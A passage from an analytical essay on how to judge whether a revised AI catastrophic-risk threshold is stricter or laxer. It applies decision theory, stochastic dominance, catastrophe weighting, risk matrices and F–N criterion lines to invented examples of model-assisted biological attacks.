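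Data can sometimes determine the width of the set. Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory and Econometric Inference* suggests treating ordinary statistical confidence regions as sets of beliefs. Suppose intelligence agencies had recorded three attempts by expert teams in 15 years, an average of 0.2 a year. The standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.58 a year. With A's other estimates, the verdict changes at 0.27 a year, well inside the interval, so three attempts aren't enough to settle it. At the same average rate, it would take more than 200 years of records to bring the top of the interval below 0.27. Confidence intervals are more useful for quantities that researchers can measure repeatedly, such as how many novices complete a laboratory task with a model's help.

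When the estimates disagree, someone still has to choose a threshold. Bewley adds an assumption of inertia, under which the decision-maker keeps the status quo unless an alternative is preferable. With all four assessors in the set, a developer would keep whichever threshold it already had, old or new. This gives developers a reason to publish a revision before anyone else has assessed it. Another rule is to judge each threshold by the highest estimate of the harm it leaves. That estimate is D's 2,002 for the new threshold and C's 1,625 for the old one, so this rule favours the old threshold. The rule always produces a verdict, but here D's estimate alone decided it.

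Even unanimous agreement can mislead when assessors reject each other's reasons for it. Suppose two assessors both give M2 a 0.4 chance. The first thinks that M1 is very unlikely (0.02) but that expert teams attack once a year. The second thinks that M1 is as likely as M2 but that expert teams attack once in 50 years. Both prefer the new threshold. By the first's estimates, it catches 2,800 expected deaths a year and lets through 1,000. By the second's, it catches 840 and lets through 408. But if the first is right about the attacks and the second is right about M1, the new threshold catches 2,800 expected deaths a year and lets through about 20,000.

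Economists call this spurious unanimity. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, study how a society should combine the preferences of people whose beliefs are too imprecise to rank every option. They prove that one natural way of respecting unanimity leads in most cases to a rule under which a single person's tastes prevail, which they attribute to spurious unanimity. They then weaken the principle so that society need not follow such agreement, and the resulting rules keep every combination of plausible beliefs. The practical lesson for thresholds is to combine inputs from different assessors before announcing that the assessors agree. This widens the set of estimates to consider, so fewer comparisons produce a verdict.

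### Stochastic dominance

The methods so far deal with disputes about probabilities. People may also disagree about values, such as whether one attack that kills 100,000 people is worse than ten attacks that kill 10,000 each. Stochastic dominance is a way to compare whole distributions of harm without settling that question.

One distribution of losses is better than another by first-order dominance if its chance of at least N deaths is no higher for every N and lower for some N. Everyone who prefers fewer deaths then has to prefer the first distribution, however they weigh large disasters against small ones.

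Second-order dominance compares expected deaths beyond a floor. With a floor of 10,000, for example, an attack that kills 100,000 people counts as 90,000. One distribution is better than another in this sense if its expected deaths beyond the floor are no higher for any floor from zero up, and lower for at least one. The verdict holds for everyone who prefers fewer deaths and thinks each additional death in a disaster matters at least as much as the one before.

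The table shows the harm that remains under three thresholds, again with invented numbers. P leaves a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills exactly 10,000 people, Q leaves a 2% yearly chance of the same attack, and R leaves a 0.1% yearly chance of one that kills 100,000.

| Threshold | Chance of at least 10,000 deaths | Chance of at least 100,000 deaths | Expected deaths | Expected deaths beyond the first 10,000 |
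|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1% | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Q | 2% | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| R | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100 | 90 |

P is better than Q by first-order dominance. It isn't better than R by that test, because an attack is ten times as likely under P. But P and R have the same expected deaths, and R concentrates them in a rarer and larger disaster, so P is better than R by second-order dominance. Rheinberger and Treich (2016) use this comparison in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* to define when one risk is more catastrophic than another with the same expected deaths. Neither kind of dominance ranks Q against R, because Q has twice the expected deaths but only R can lead to 100,000 deaths at once.

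M1 and M2 are like R and Q. After allowing for the chance that each model exists, the new threshold leaves an average of 0.001 attacks a year that kill at least 10,000 people, and the old one leaves 0.084. For attacks that kill at least 100,000, the figures are 0.001 and 0.004. The order reverses for attacks that kill at least a million, where the new threshold still leaves 0.001 a year and the old one leaves none. Second-order dominance doesn't rank the two thresholds either, because the new one leaves fewer expected deaths in total but more beyond the first 10,000 in each attack (990 a year against 360).

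Dominance usually fails because of the very largest disaster. Any extra chance of it, however small, stops a distribution from dominating, even if that distribution is far better everywhere else. So the method is most sensitive to the part of the distribution that people know least about. It also needs everyone to accept the same two distributions. If they don't, an assessor could require dominance under every estimate in a set, but few mixed changes would pass.

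### A precedent from poverty research

Economists who measure poverty have a similar problem. Whether one region is poorer than another can depend on where a researcher draws the poverty line, and measuring health or education as well as income requires more lines. With two lines, someone might count as poor for falling below either, only for falling below both, or under some rule in between. Duclos, Sahn and Younger (2006), in *Robust Multidimensional Poverty Comparisons*, developed tests of whether a ranking holds across many possible lines and many ways of combining the dimensions, including all of these.

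A companion paper, *Robust Multidimensional Poverty Comparisons with Discrete Indicators of Well-being* (2006), is closer to the case of AI thresholds because one of its dimensions is a set of ranked classes, like novices and expert teams. To compare regions A and B, the researchers divide people into groups by need. With two groups, they first calculate the share of each region's population that is in the needier group and below an income line, for every line up to an agreed maximum. They then do the same for both groups together, up to the second group's maximum. If A's share is larger in every comparison, every poverty index in a broad class will show more poverty in A. The class includes indices that give very different weights to the two dimensions. Its main restriction is that extra income must reduce measured poverty at least as much for someone in a needier group as for someone in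 a less needy one.

One of their examples asks whether child allowances or pensions do more to reduce poverty in Romania. The answer could depend on how much more income a large household is assumed to need, so they avoid choosing a figure and treat household size as the second dimension. The diamond also appears when they group people by both literacy and the right to vote. People with neither are worst off and people with both are best off, but literate people without a vote and illiterate people with one have no obvious order. The researchers therefore run the test with both orders and accept only a result that holds in each.

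A comparable test for AI thresholds would vary the severity floor. In the M1 and M2 example, the new threshold leaves fewer attacks at every floor up to 100,000 deaths. That range includes the floor of just over 50 people killed or seriously injured in California's law and the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. An assessor who worries most about novices, because they are so numerous, could also compare attacks by novices alone before comparing attacks by everyone. The new threshold never leaves more attacks by novices than the old one, and it leaves more attacks overall only at floors above 100,000 deaths.

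Counting attacks ignores how far each one exceeds the floor, just as counting the poor ignores how poor they are. Duclos and colleagues' second-order test accounts for this by using the poverty gap, the average distance by which people fall short of the line. For attacks, the equivalent is the number of deaths beyond the floor. By that measure, the new threshold is stricter only for floors below about 2,400 deaths. Anyone who calls it stricter has to say which measure they mean and which floors they tested.

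Adding a second measure can make it impossible to rank two cases that a single measure ranked clearly. *Robust Multidimensional Spatial Poverty Comparisons in Ghana, Madagascar, and Uganda* compared towns in one region with the countryside in another. Judged by household spending alone, the towns almost always had less poverty. When children's height for their age was also counted, it was no longer always possible to draw that conclusion.

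Researchers may only need to test a small number of the possible definitions. For measures that count how many kinds of deprivation a person suffers, *Robustness tests for multidimensional poverty comparisons* proves that the possible definitions fall into a finite number of types. Researchers can sample definitions at random and estimate how many types they have missed.

### Giving extra weight to catastrophes

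Expected harm gives every death the same weight, whether the attack is small or huge. Someone who thinks disasters get more than proportionally worse as deaths rise can raise the number of deaths to a power above 1. With a power of 1.2, an attack that kills 1,000 people counts as about 3,980 units, and one that kills a million counts as about 15.8 million.

The figure of 1.2 has a precedent in nuclear safety. In 1980 an advisory committee to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed numerical safety goals for reactors, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the committee wanted to give plants an incentive to reduce the potential for catastrophic accidents. It left later deaths from cancer at their calculated number. It also suggested that plants should spend up to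 $5 million to avert each early death, counted with the extra weight, and up to $1 million for each death from cancer. The goals that the Commission adopted for a trial in 1983 had no such coefficient. They limited the risk of death from a reactor to 0.1% of the risk from other causes, so one large accident counted the same as many small ones that added up to the same risk. (Some regulators build in the aversion differently, by requiring large accidents to be disproportionately rare.)

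The table shows how different powers affect the comparison of M1 and M2.

| Power applied to each death toll | Newly let through (M1) | Newly caught (M2) | Threshold that leaves less weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 111 | 247 | New |
| 1 | 1,002 | 1,200 | New |
| 1.05 | 1,998 | 1,979 | Nearly tied |
| 1.2 | about 15,850 | about 9,050 | Old |

The new threshold is stricter by ordinary expected harm and laxer if the power is 1.2. The two thresholds tie at a power of about 1.05, so the new one becomes laxer once a death in an attack that kills a million people counts for about a quarter more than a death in one that kills 10,000. Many people would find that difference modest. If the new threshold had been stricter by second-order dominance, it would have been stricter for every power from 1 upwards.

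A 2007 thought experiment by Sunstein, which Rheinberger and Treich discuss, supports giving extra weight to very large losses. One problem has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, a second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and a third is certain to kill 200. All three have an expected toll of 200 deaths. Sunstein would give priority to the first because losing two-thirds of the US population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. A country that lost so many people might also lose its hospitals, food supply and government, and survivors would suffer in ways that the death toll doesn't include.

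That is a good reason to include indirect harms, but not necessarily to raise N to a power. If analysts can estimate how many more people would die if hospitals collapsed, they can add those deaths to N. Raising the larger N to a power might then count the same harm twice. A single power also applies the same adjustment at every scale, although societal collapse is a concern at 200 million deaths and not at 200.

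Surveys give little support for the extra weight. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies in which people chose between risks to other people's lives. People tended to accept the more catastrophic option in 13 and to avoid it in three, and the other three were mixed. For instance, in a survey of 222 people about the London Underground, 67% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, while 20% thought the opposite. The power of 0.84 in the table comes from a study of road accidents in which people gave more weight to how often accidents happened than to how many people died.

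But applying 0.84 to a biological attack would be a mistake, because that study concerned between one and six deaths a year, and most of the others involved fewer than 1,000. Answers also depend heavily on wording. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, 78% of people preferred a gamble to a certain loss of life when the question emphasised deaths, but 72% preferred the certain outcome when it emphasised lives saved. People also seem to become numb as the number of deaths grows, so their answers may reflect a failure to imagine a million deaths more than a considered view.

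Aversion to catastrophes can conflict with fairness too. In one study, 53 participants had to decide how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could divide it so that everyone had a 10% chance of dying, or so that half had a 5% chance and the other half 15%. Both divisions led to ten expected deaths, but the equal one made a very high toll slightly more likely. Someone who cared only about avoiding catastrophe would therefore have chosen the unequal division, but 52 participants chose the equal one.

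*Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) rejects calculating an accident's social cost from the number of deaths, arguing that accidents also matter as signals of future trouble. An AI-assisted attack that killed three people could be extremely important if it showed that novices could now make a pathogen, while a larger attack by familiar methods might reveal nothing new. Raising the number of deaths, N, to any power would not capture that difference.

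### When the average depends on the rarest events

Catastrophes may decide the comparison even for people who give them no extra weight. Some harms have heavy tails, which means that very large events are rare but still contribute substantially to the average. Suppose that each tenfold increase in the death toll makes an attack ten times less likely. Attacks that kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people then contribute as many expected deaths as attacks that kill between 10 million and 100 million. The range from 1,000 deaths to the world's population of about eight billion spans nearly seven tenfold steps, three of which are below a million. An estimate that stopped at a million deaths would therefore miss more than half of the expected deaths in that range. If deaths were raised to the power of 1.2 to give catastrophes extra weight, each step would contribute about 1.6 times as much as the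 one before, and the total would depend mainly on events that nobody has observed.

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that cost-benefit analysis can't assess risks with sufficiently heavy tails, a claim he called the dismal theorem. In his models of climate change, the expected loss has no limit, so it outweighs everything else in the calculation. As Rheinberger and Treich note, other economists have questioned the result's assumptions about people's preferences. Deaths can't exceed the number of people alive, so expected deaths are always finite, but they can still depend heavily on where an analyst cuts off the tail.

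The comparison of M1 and M2 assumes that a successful expert attack with M1 kills exactly a million people, and the result is very sensitive to that assumption. If there were a one-in-500 chance that such an attack killed 100 million instead, M1's contribution would rise by 198 expected deaths a year, and the new threshold would no longer have the lower expected death toll. On these numbers, an attack of that size would happen about once in 500,000 years, so no record of past attacks could confirm or rule out that chance. Defending the new threshold on the ground of expected harm therefore requires an argument about how large an attack with M1 could become, such as a limit on how far a pathogen could spread before people contained it.

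## How do risk matrices trade likelihood against severity?

Many engineers compare rare disasters with frequent small accidents using a risk matrix, a grid that assigns a risk level, usually shown as a colour, to each pairing of a likelihood class with a severity class. An engineer only has to judge which two classes a risk falls into. There is little data on AI-assisted attacks, and *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) observes that people often recommend matrices when they have little or no data. Whoever colours the grid decides how to weigh likelihood against severity, often without explaining the choice.

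### A matrix with tenfold steps

In this invented matrix, each class covers a tenfold range and includes its lower limit.

| Attacks a year | 100–1,000 deaths each | 1,000–10,000 | 10,000–100,000 | 100,000–1 million | 1–10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–1 | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| 0.01–0.1 | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.001–0.01 | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
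| 0.0001–0.001 | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0.00001–0.0001 | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

Each cell's colour depends on the sum of its row and column numbers, with rows numbered from 1 for the rarest attacks to 5 for the most frequent and columns from 1 for the fewest deaths to 5 for the most. Sums of 5 or less are green, 6 and 7 are yellow, and 8 or more are red.

A step to the right adds one to the total and a step down subtracts one, so a tenfold increase in deaths offsets a tenfold decrease in frequency. This is the matrix's exchange rate, meaning how much movement on one axis offsets a given movement on another. Expected harm has the same exchange rate. For example, 0.01 attacks a year that kill 1,000 people each and 0.001 attacks a year that kill 10,000 each both average ten deaths a year.

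The trade-off between likelihood and severity depends on the width of the classes, which the colours don't show. If each severity class covered only a threefold range and the colours stayed the same, an event that killed three times as many people but happened a tenth as often would get the same rating. That is like raising each death toll to a power of about 2.1, which implies a much stronger aversion to catastrophes than the power of 1.2 once proposed for nuclear reactors.

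A threshold's position on the grid is that of the mildest risk that meets it. For example, a threshold might cover any model that would lead to at least 0.01 attacks a year killing at least 1,000 people each. The mildest risk it covers is yellow. If a revision lowers the frequency to 0.001 and raises the death toll to 10,000, the mildest risk moves one step down and one to the right and stays yellow. The change is mixed, but neutral by this matrix. If the revision raises the death toll to 1 million instead, the mildest risk covered becomes red. By this matrix, the threshold is then laxer, because a risk has to be worse to trigger safeguards.

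But a risk can change a lot without changing colour. If the mildest risk had a frequency of 0.001 and a death toll of 100,000, it would still be yellow, but it would average 100 deaths a year instead of 10. Yellow covers everything from 10 expected deaths a year to almost 10,000.

Even a single cell covers a nearly hundredfold range of expected deaths. For instance, a developer could tighten a threshold by lowering the required frequency from 0.06 to 0.05 a year and loosen it by raising the required death toll from 1,000 to 9,000. Both versions fall in the same cell, so the matrix would show no change, but expected deaths from the mildest risk that triggers safeguards would rise from 60 a year to 450.

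### Where the actor and the capability go

In a risk matrix, the actor and the amount of help the model gives count only through the frequency of attacks, because neither has its own axis. The choice of actor affects how many people might try and how skilled they are, and the model's capability affects how often they succeed.

Combining the number of attempts and their chance of success into one likelihood loses information. Ten attempts a year by novices with a 2% chance of success and 0.4 attempts a year by expert teams with a 50% chance both come to 0.2 successful attacks a year, so they belong in the same likelihood row. A revision that replaced one group with the other might not change the cell's colour, but the developer might need different safeguards. New evidence about how many novices want to attack would also change only the first estimate.

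The frequency of attacks doesn't show how many the model caused. A common kind of attack would appear in a high-likelihood row even if AI made no difference to it. To represent an uplift condition, a developer would have to count only the additional attacks the model caused.

The old and new thresholds give different results for models M1 and M2, which illustrate another problem. The frequencies in the table use the earlier invented numbers and allow for the chance that someone builds each model.

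| Source of attacks | Attacks a year | Deaths per attack | Colour | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, expert teams | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | Red | 1,000 |
| M1, novices | 0.02 | 100 | Green | 2 |
| M2, expert teams | 0.004 | 100,000 | Yellow | 400 |
| M2, novices | 0.08 | 10,000 | Yellow | 800 |

M2 causes more expected deaths in total than M1, as the earlier calculation showed, but M1 has the only red cell. M2's deaths are split between two yellow cells, and the matrix has no rule for adding two yellows. Anyone who judged by the worst colour would therefore conclude that M1 is the greater danger and that the new threshold, which misses M1, is laxer.

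The red cell is also sensitive to small changes, because M1's expert attacks are exactly at the lower limits of their classes. If expert teams made 0.19 attempts a year instead of 0.2, the frequency would fall to 0.00095, the cell would be yellow, and the matrix would no longer favour either threshold.

### The US military's matrix

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, contains one of the best-known risk matrices. Weapons programmes use it to rate equipment hazards, and the rating determines who has to accept the risk. In an example from the previous version, the department's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), or MIL-STD-882D, a programme manager could accept a Medium risk but only a top acquisition official could accept a High one.

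| Chance over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 10% or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1% to 10% | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 0.1% to 1% | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: one in a million to 0.1% | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: less than one in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

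A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that designers have removed. The percentages are an example from an optional appendix, and programmes without suitable data use the verbal descriptions instead.

The exchange rate between likelihood and severity varies across this grid, mainly because the Remote category covers a thousandfold range of probabilities. Suppose one hazard has a 0.5% chance of causing a $2 million loss, and another has a two-in-a-million chance of causing a $20 million loss. Both are rated Serious, but the first has an expected loss of $10,000 and the second $40. A third hazard with a 50% chance of causing a $90,000 loss is rated only Medium, although its expected loss is $45,000. The Department might reasonably want senior officials to examine possible disasters even if their expected losses are small, but the standard doesn't explain why chances of one in a million and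 nearly one in a thousand should get the same treatment.

Slides published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, give a less principled reason for the jump from one in a thousand to one in a million. The committee that chose the limits didn't have enough levels to move in tenfold steps. The one-in-a-million figure came from work on munitions, where it had seemed too low to reach.

The severity categories would be of little use for AI thresholds, because a single death already counts as Catastrophic. A developer could raise its severity floor from 1,000 deaths to 10,000, and the threshold would stay in the same column.

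### How the categories changed between versions

The limits for financial loss rose between versions D and E, but not all by the same factor.

| Category | Harm to people, both versions | Loss in version D | Loss in version E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | More than $1 million | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $200,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million |
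| Marginal | Injury or illness causing lost workdays | $10,000 to $200,000 | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness causing no lost workdays | $2,000 to $10,000 | Less than $100,000 |

The lower limits for Catastrophic and Marginal rose tenfold, and the limit for Critical rose fivefold. Smith (2008), in *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882*, described a draft of the changes and said the committee wanted amounts that suited current programmes and a logarithmic progression, in which each category starts at ten times the one below. US consumer prices rose by only about a third between 2000 and 2012, so inflation over that period explains little of the increase.

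The risk levels in the grid stayed the same, so the new limits loosened the standard for financial losses. A 0.5% chance of losing $3 million was High in version D and became Serious in version E. But the Department also tightened the environmental part of the Catastrophic category. Version D required irreversible severe damage that violated a law or regulation, while version E requires only an irreversible significant impact, so lawful damage now counts. The revision therefore loosened one part of the severity axis and tightened another, and comparing only the two grids would miss both changes.

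The Department also made the tables harder to avoid. In version D they were suggestions in an appendix that applied "unless otherwise specified". Under version E, a programme needs formal approval to use different ones.

Version E is still in use, with one amendment. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes that amendment, Change 1 from September 2023, which added provisions on harm to civilians, and lists no changes to the risk tables. In October 2024, *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, but a version F still needed the group's recommendation and a council's approval. Version F does not appear to have come out since. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited version E with Change 1 in safety rules issued in May for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex,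 a test centre.

Those rules discourage analysts from moving a risk diagonally on the matrix, that is, claiming that precautions have made it both less likely and less severe. The stated reason is that the scales aren't logarithmic on both axes, so a step on one isn't proportional to a step on the other. Analysts who do claim a diagonal move must say which precautions reduce the probability and which reduce the severity. They must also rate harm to people, equipment, the environment and operations separately, because a measure that protects one may not protect another. An AI developer could borrow both rules by stating how a revision affects each axis and rating attacks by novices and expert teams separately.

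### What Cox proved about matrices

The risk analyst Tony Cox asked what a matrix would need in order to rank risks sensibly. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, measures frequency and severity on scales from 0 to 1, divides each scale into equal classes, and defines risk as frequency multiplied by severity. He proposes three conditions:

- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
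- Betweenness: a risk that grows gradually in both frequency and severity can't jump from green to red without passing through another colour.
- Consistent colouring: a cell is red if it contains risks as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in green cells. The reverse holds for green, and the remaining cells get an intermediate colour.

Cox proves that a matrix meeting all three conditions must be entirely green in its lowest row and lowest column, and can't have any red in its second-lowest row or column. The lowest severity column can't contain red because each of its cells includes severities close to zero, so some risks in each cell are tiny, however frequent the events are. A red cell there would contain risks smaller than some in green cells.

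Red can't appear in the next column because it would share an edge with a green cell. Risk varies along that edge, so a risk on the red side near the bottom would be smaller than one on the green side near the top, which breaks weak consistency. An organisation that wants to colour frequent minor accidents red therefore can't meet Cox's conditions on such a grid.

This result doesn't apply to the invented matrix with tenfold steps, because its lowest classes have lower limits well above zero. That matrix is weakly consistent, because a green risk is always below 100 expected deaths a year and a red one is always at least 1,000. But many real matrices have lowest classes with no lower limit, such as "less than one in a million", so some of their cells include risks close to zero.

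Even a well-coloured matrix can't tell many risks apart. According to Cox, typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They give the same rating to very different risks and sometimes rate the smaller of two risks higher.

### When a matrix does worse than chance

Cox's most damaging example is a matrix with only four cells. Frequency and severity are each "low" below 0.5 and "high" above it. A risk is Low if both are low, High if both are high, and Medium otherwise. Suppose that more severe events are always rarer, with frequency equal to 0.75 minus severity. Three points on that line show how the matrix rates such risks.

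| Severity | Frequency | Rating | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.09 |

Every Medium risk on the line is below 0.125 and every Low risk is above it. Someone using the matrix to choose between a Medium and a Low risk would deal with the wrong one every time, while a coin toss would be right half the time. Cox calls a matrix "worse than useless" in such cases. They may be common, since organisations often face a mix of frequent minor problems and rare serious ones, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) points out in its explanation of the paper.

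Mixed changes produce the same pattern. If a revision lowers the required likelihood and raises the severity floor, the old and new conditions lie on a falling line like Cox's, with higher severity paired with lower likelihood. The risks that the two versions leave uncovered may also lie on such a line, as with M2's frequent smaller attacks and M1's rare enormous ones.

How well a matrix ranks risks on a falling line depends on its scales. With tenfold steps, a mixed change at the usual exchange rate stays on a single diagonal, so the matrix often can't rank the two versions, where Cox's four cells would rank them wrongly. It can still misrank risks in neighbouring colours, as it did with M1 and M2, but a single yellow risk in that matrix can exceed a red one by at most a factor of ten. This limits the size of the error, but many disputed revisions could involve smaller differences.

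### Ranking reversals in the oil industry

Some organisations score the likelihood and severity classes and multiply the scores. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, criticise this practice in the oil and gas industry. One of their objections is that the ranking of risks can depend on whether the largest or the smallest number stands for the worst class.

In an invented example on the five-by-five grid, risk A is in the lowest class for likelihood and the highest for severity, so it scores 1 × 5 = 5. Risk B is in the middle class for likelihood and the second lowest for severity, so it scores 3 × 2 = 6 and ranks as worse. Reversing the numbering so that 1 is worst changes the ranking, even though the risks are the same. A now scores 5 × 1 = 5 and B scores 3 × 4 = 12, and because lower scores are now worse, A ranks as worse than B.

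Adding the scores avoids this reversal and makes more sense when each class is ten times the one below it. Each extra point then means ten times the frequency or ten times the deaths, so adding the scores corresponds to multiplying frequency by deaths. When the scores are added, A is worse under either numbering. A developer that multiplied scores could make a mixed change look like an improvement or a deterioration by choosing how to number the classes.

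A related master's thesis, *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), reviewed 30 papers from the Society of Petroleum Engineers and several risk-management standards. According to a synopsis of the research in the industry magazine JPT, most of the papers coloured their matrices inconsistently, and some of their red cells contained less risk than some of their yellow ones. Small changes to the limits between classes can also change how the risks rank. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, a report of a talk by Bratvold, notes that the standards he cited don't mention this problem.

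### How people read matrices

A flawed matrix might still be worth using if it helped people understand risks. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested this in two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants. Matrices weren't always better than plain text. When the scales were uneven, people understood a matrix better if its labels rose in proportion to the quantities, for example 1, 10 and 100 instead of 1, 2 and 3. Among 404 participants in the first experiment who had used risk matrices before, the format made no significant difference to how well they compared risks.

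Participants also tended to prefer reducing the impact of a risk to reducing its likelihood, and better designs didn't remove this preference. If readers of AI frameworks share it, they may give too much weight to the severity axis when judging a mixed change.

The Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind these experiments, also reports that people favoured actions that moved a risk into a different colour. This bias was strongest among highly numerate people, who are the most likely to use matrices at work. The Centre recommends leaving out colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade. A developer that wanted praise for a small tightening could set the class limits so that the change moved the risk from red to yellow.

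### Defences and better designs

Supporters usually don't claim that matrices rank risks accurately. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends them for quickly identifying the most significant issues, so that senior managers aren't overwhelmed by minor ones. It also suggests using a matrix to indicate how much a proposed design change matters. Cox's criticisms don't rule out these uses. A matrix with tenfold steps can reliably separate a one-in-ten chance of a million deaths from a one-in-10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths, which may be all that a team with hundreds of hazards needs.

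Nijs Jan Duijm took a middle position in *Recommendations on the use and design of risk matrices* (2015). He advised designers to base the colours on an explicit definition of risk that rises with both likelihood and consequence, and to decide openly how much extra weight to give major accidents. He also proposed replacing the grid with a continuous-scale diagram.

That would reveal changes hidden within a cell. The revision from 0.06 attacks and 1,000 deaths to 0.05 attacks and 9,000 deaths would move a point almost a whole class to the right but hardly down. Readers could see which direction the point had moved further in, although they would still have to estimate the frequencies.

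Wolters Kluwer, an information company that writes about workplace safety, recommends spending time on mapping out how accidents could happen and checking that the most important controls work, rather than on long debates over whether a probability is a 3 or a 4. For an AI developer, that would mean studying how an expert team might use M1 and whether safeguards would stop it. This is useful whichever threshold the developer adopts, but it doesn't tell an outsider whether a revision was stricter.

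### F–N lines

Regulators of chemical plants and transport routes often use a diagram with continuous scales. The horizontal axis is a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis is F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N people or more. An analyst plots a curve for a plant, and the regulator sets a limit, called a criterion line. The plant passes if its curve never rises above the line.

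TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the usual formula for the limit as C/N^α, where C sets the height of the line and α sets how steeply it falls. If α is 1, accidents that kill ten times as many people have to be ten times rarer, so F multiplied by N is the same all along the line, as Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines*. If α is 2, those accidents have to be a hundred times rarer. Some regulators choose the steeper line because of public aversion to very large accidents.

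The table compares two possible limits. Each entry is the most often that accidents of at least that size could happen.

| Deaths, N | Limit of 0.001/N | Limit of 0.01/N² | Stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 100 years | 0.001/N |
| 10 or more | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 10,000 years | Neither |
| 100 or more | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1 million years | 0.01/N² |
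| 1,000 or more | Once in 1 million years | Once in 100 million years | 0.01/N² |

The lines cross at N = 10. A regulator that replaced 0.001/N with 0.01/N² would allow ten times as many fatal accidents overall but only a hundredth as many that killed at least 1,000 people. Neither limit is stricter than the other, because each permits some plants that the other forbids. The formulas show exactly where the limit became laxer and by how much, which a change of wording in an AI framework does not.

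British and Dutch risk limits differ in both height and steepness. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a risk as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing at least 50 people exceeds one in 5,000 a year. Analysts often extend that point into a line with α = 1, which gives a limit of 0.01/N. For industrial sites, Dutch policy used a limit of 0.001/N² from ten deaths upwards, which allowed an accident killing at least 50 people at most once in 2.5 million years.

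The Dutch line is stricter than the British one because it is lower at every N. But it was a guide value that Dutch authorities could exceed if they justified doing so, while the British figure marked risks that should rarely be allowed at all. The Dutch line therefore combined a stricter trigger with a weaker commitment, as also happens with AI frameworks.

Some diagrams have two lines. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* describes one in which risks above the upper line are intolerable and those below the lower line are broadly acceptable. Between the lines, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Risktec, a safety consultancy, explains that they can stop only when further reduction is impracticable or would cost grossly more than it is worth. A regulator with two lines can also make a mixed change by tightening one and loosening the other.

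### The objection to F–N lines

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that these limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. The trouble is that a plant fails if its curve crosses the line at a single point, however far below the line the rest of the curve is.

Two hypothetical plants must meet a limit of 0.001/N on the yearly chance of an accident that kills N or more people. The first plant's risk equals the limit at every N up to 1,000 deaths, the most an accident there can cause, so it passes with about 0.0075 expected deaths a year. The second can have only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people and has a yearly chance of 0.000011. It fails because that chance is 10% above the limit at N = 100, although it has only 0.0011 expected deaths a year, about a seventh as many as the first.

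The limits can also be inconsistent when a decision involves chance, because a regulator applying them could reject each of two plants but accept a coin toss between them. Suppose one plant has a 0.00015 yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people, and another has a 0.000015 yearly chance of one that kills 100. Each chance is 50% above the limit for that number of deaths, so the regulator would reject both plants. But if the regulator tossed a coin to decide which to build, the combined yearly chances would be 0.0000825 for at least ten deaths and 0.0000075 for 100, both within the limits.

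The same flaw affects M1 and M2. With a limit of 900/N attacks a year, the old threshold passes at every N, but the new one fails at a million deaths, because it leaves 0.001 attacks a year of that size and the limit is 0.0009. The old threshold therefore rates as more protective under the F–N test, even though α is 1 and the new threshold leaves fewer expected deaths. The test result depends only on the point where each curve comes closest to the limit or exceeds it most, not on total harm.

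Evans and Verlander recommend minimizing expected disutility instead. It is calculated like expected harm but can give catastrophes extra weight, as raising death tolls to a power did earlier. The total includes every possible accident, so the result no longer depends on one point on a curve.

### Risk matrices in AI rules

The thresholds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish for biological and chemical weapons don't use a risk matrix. Under the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, however, developers should estimate the probability and severity of systemic risks, and may express the estimate as a risk matrix. The code's examples include a matrix in words, with a risk that is unlikely but high-impact, and a matrix with numerical ranges for probability and for damage in euros.

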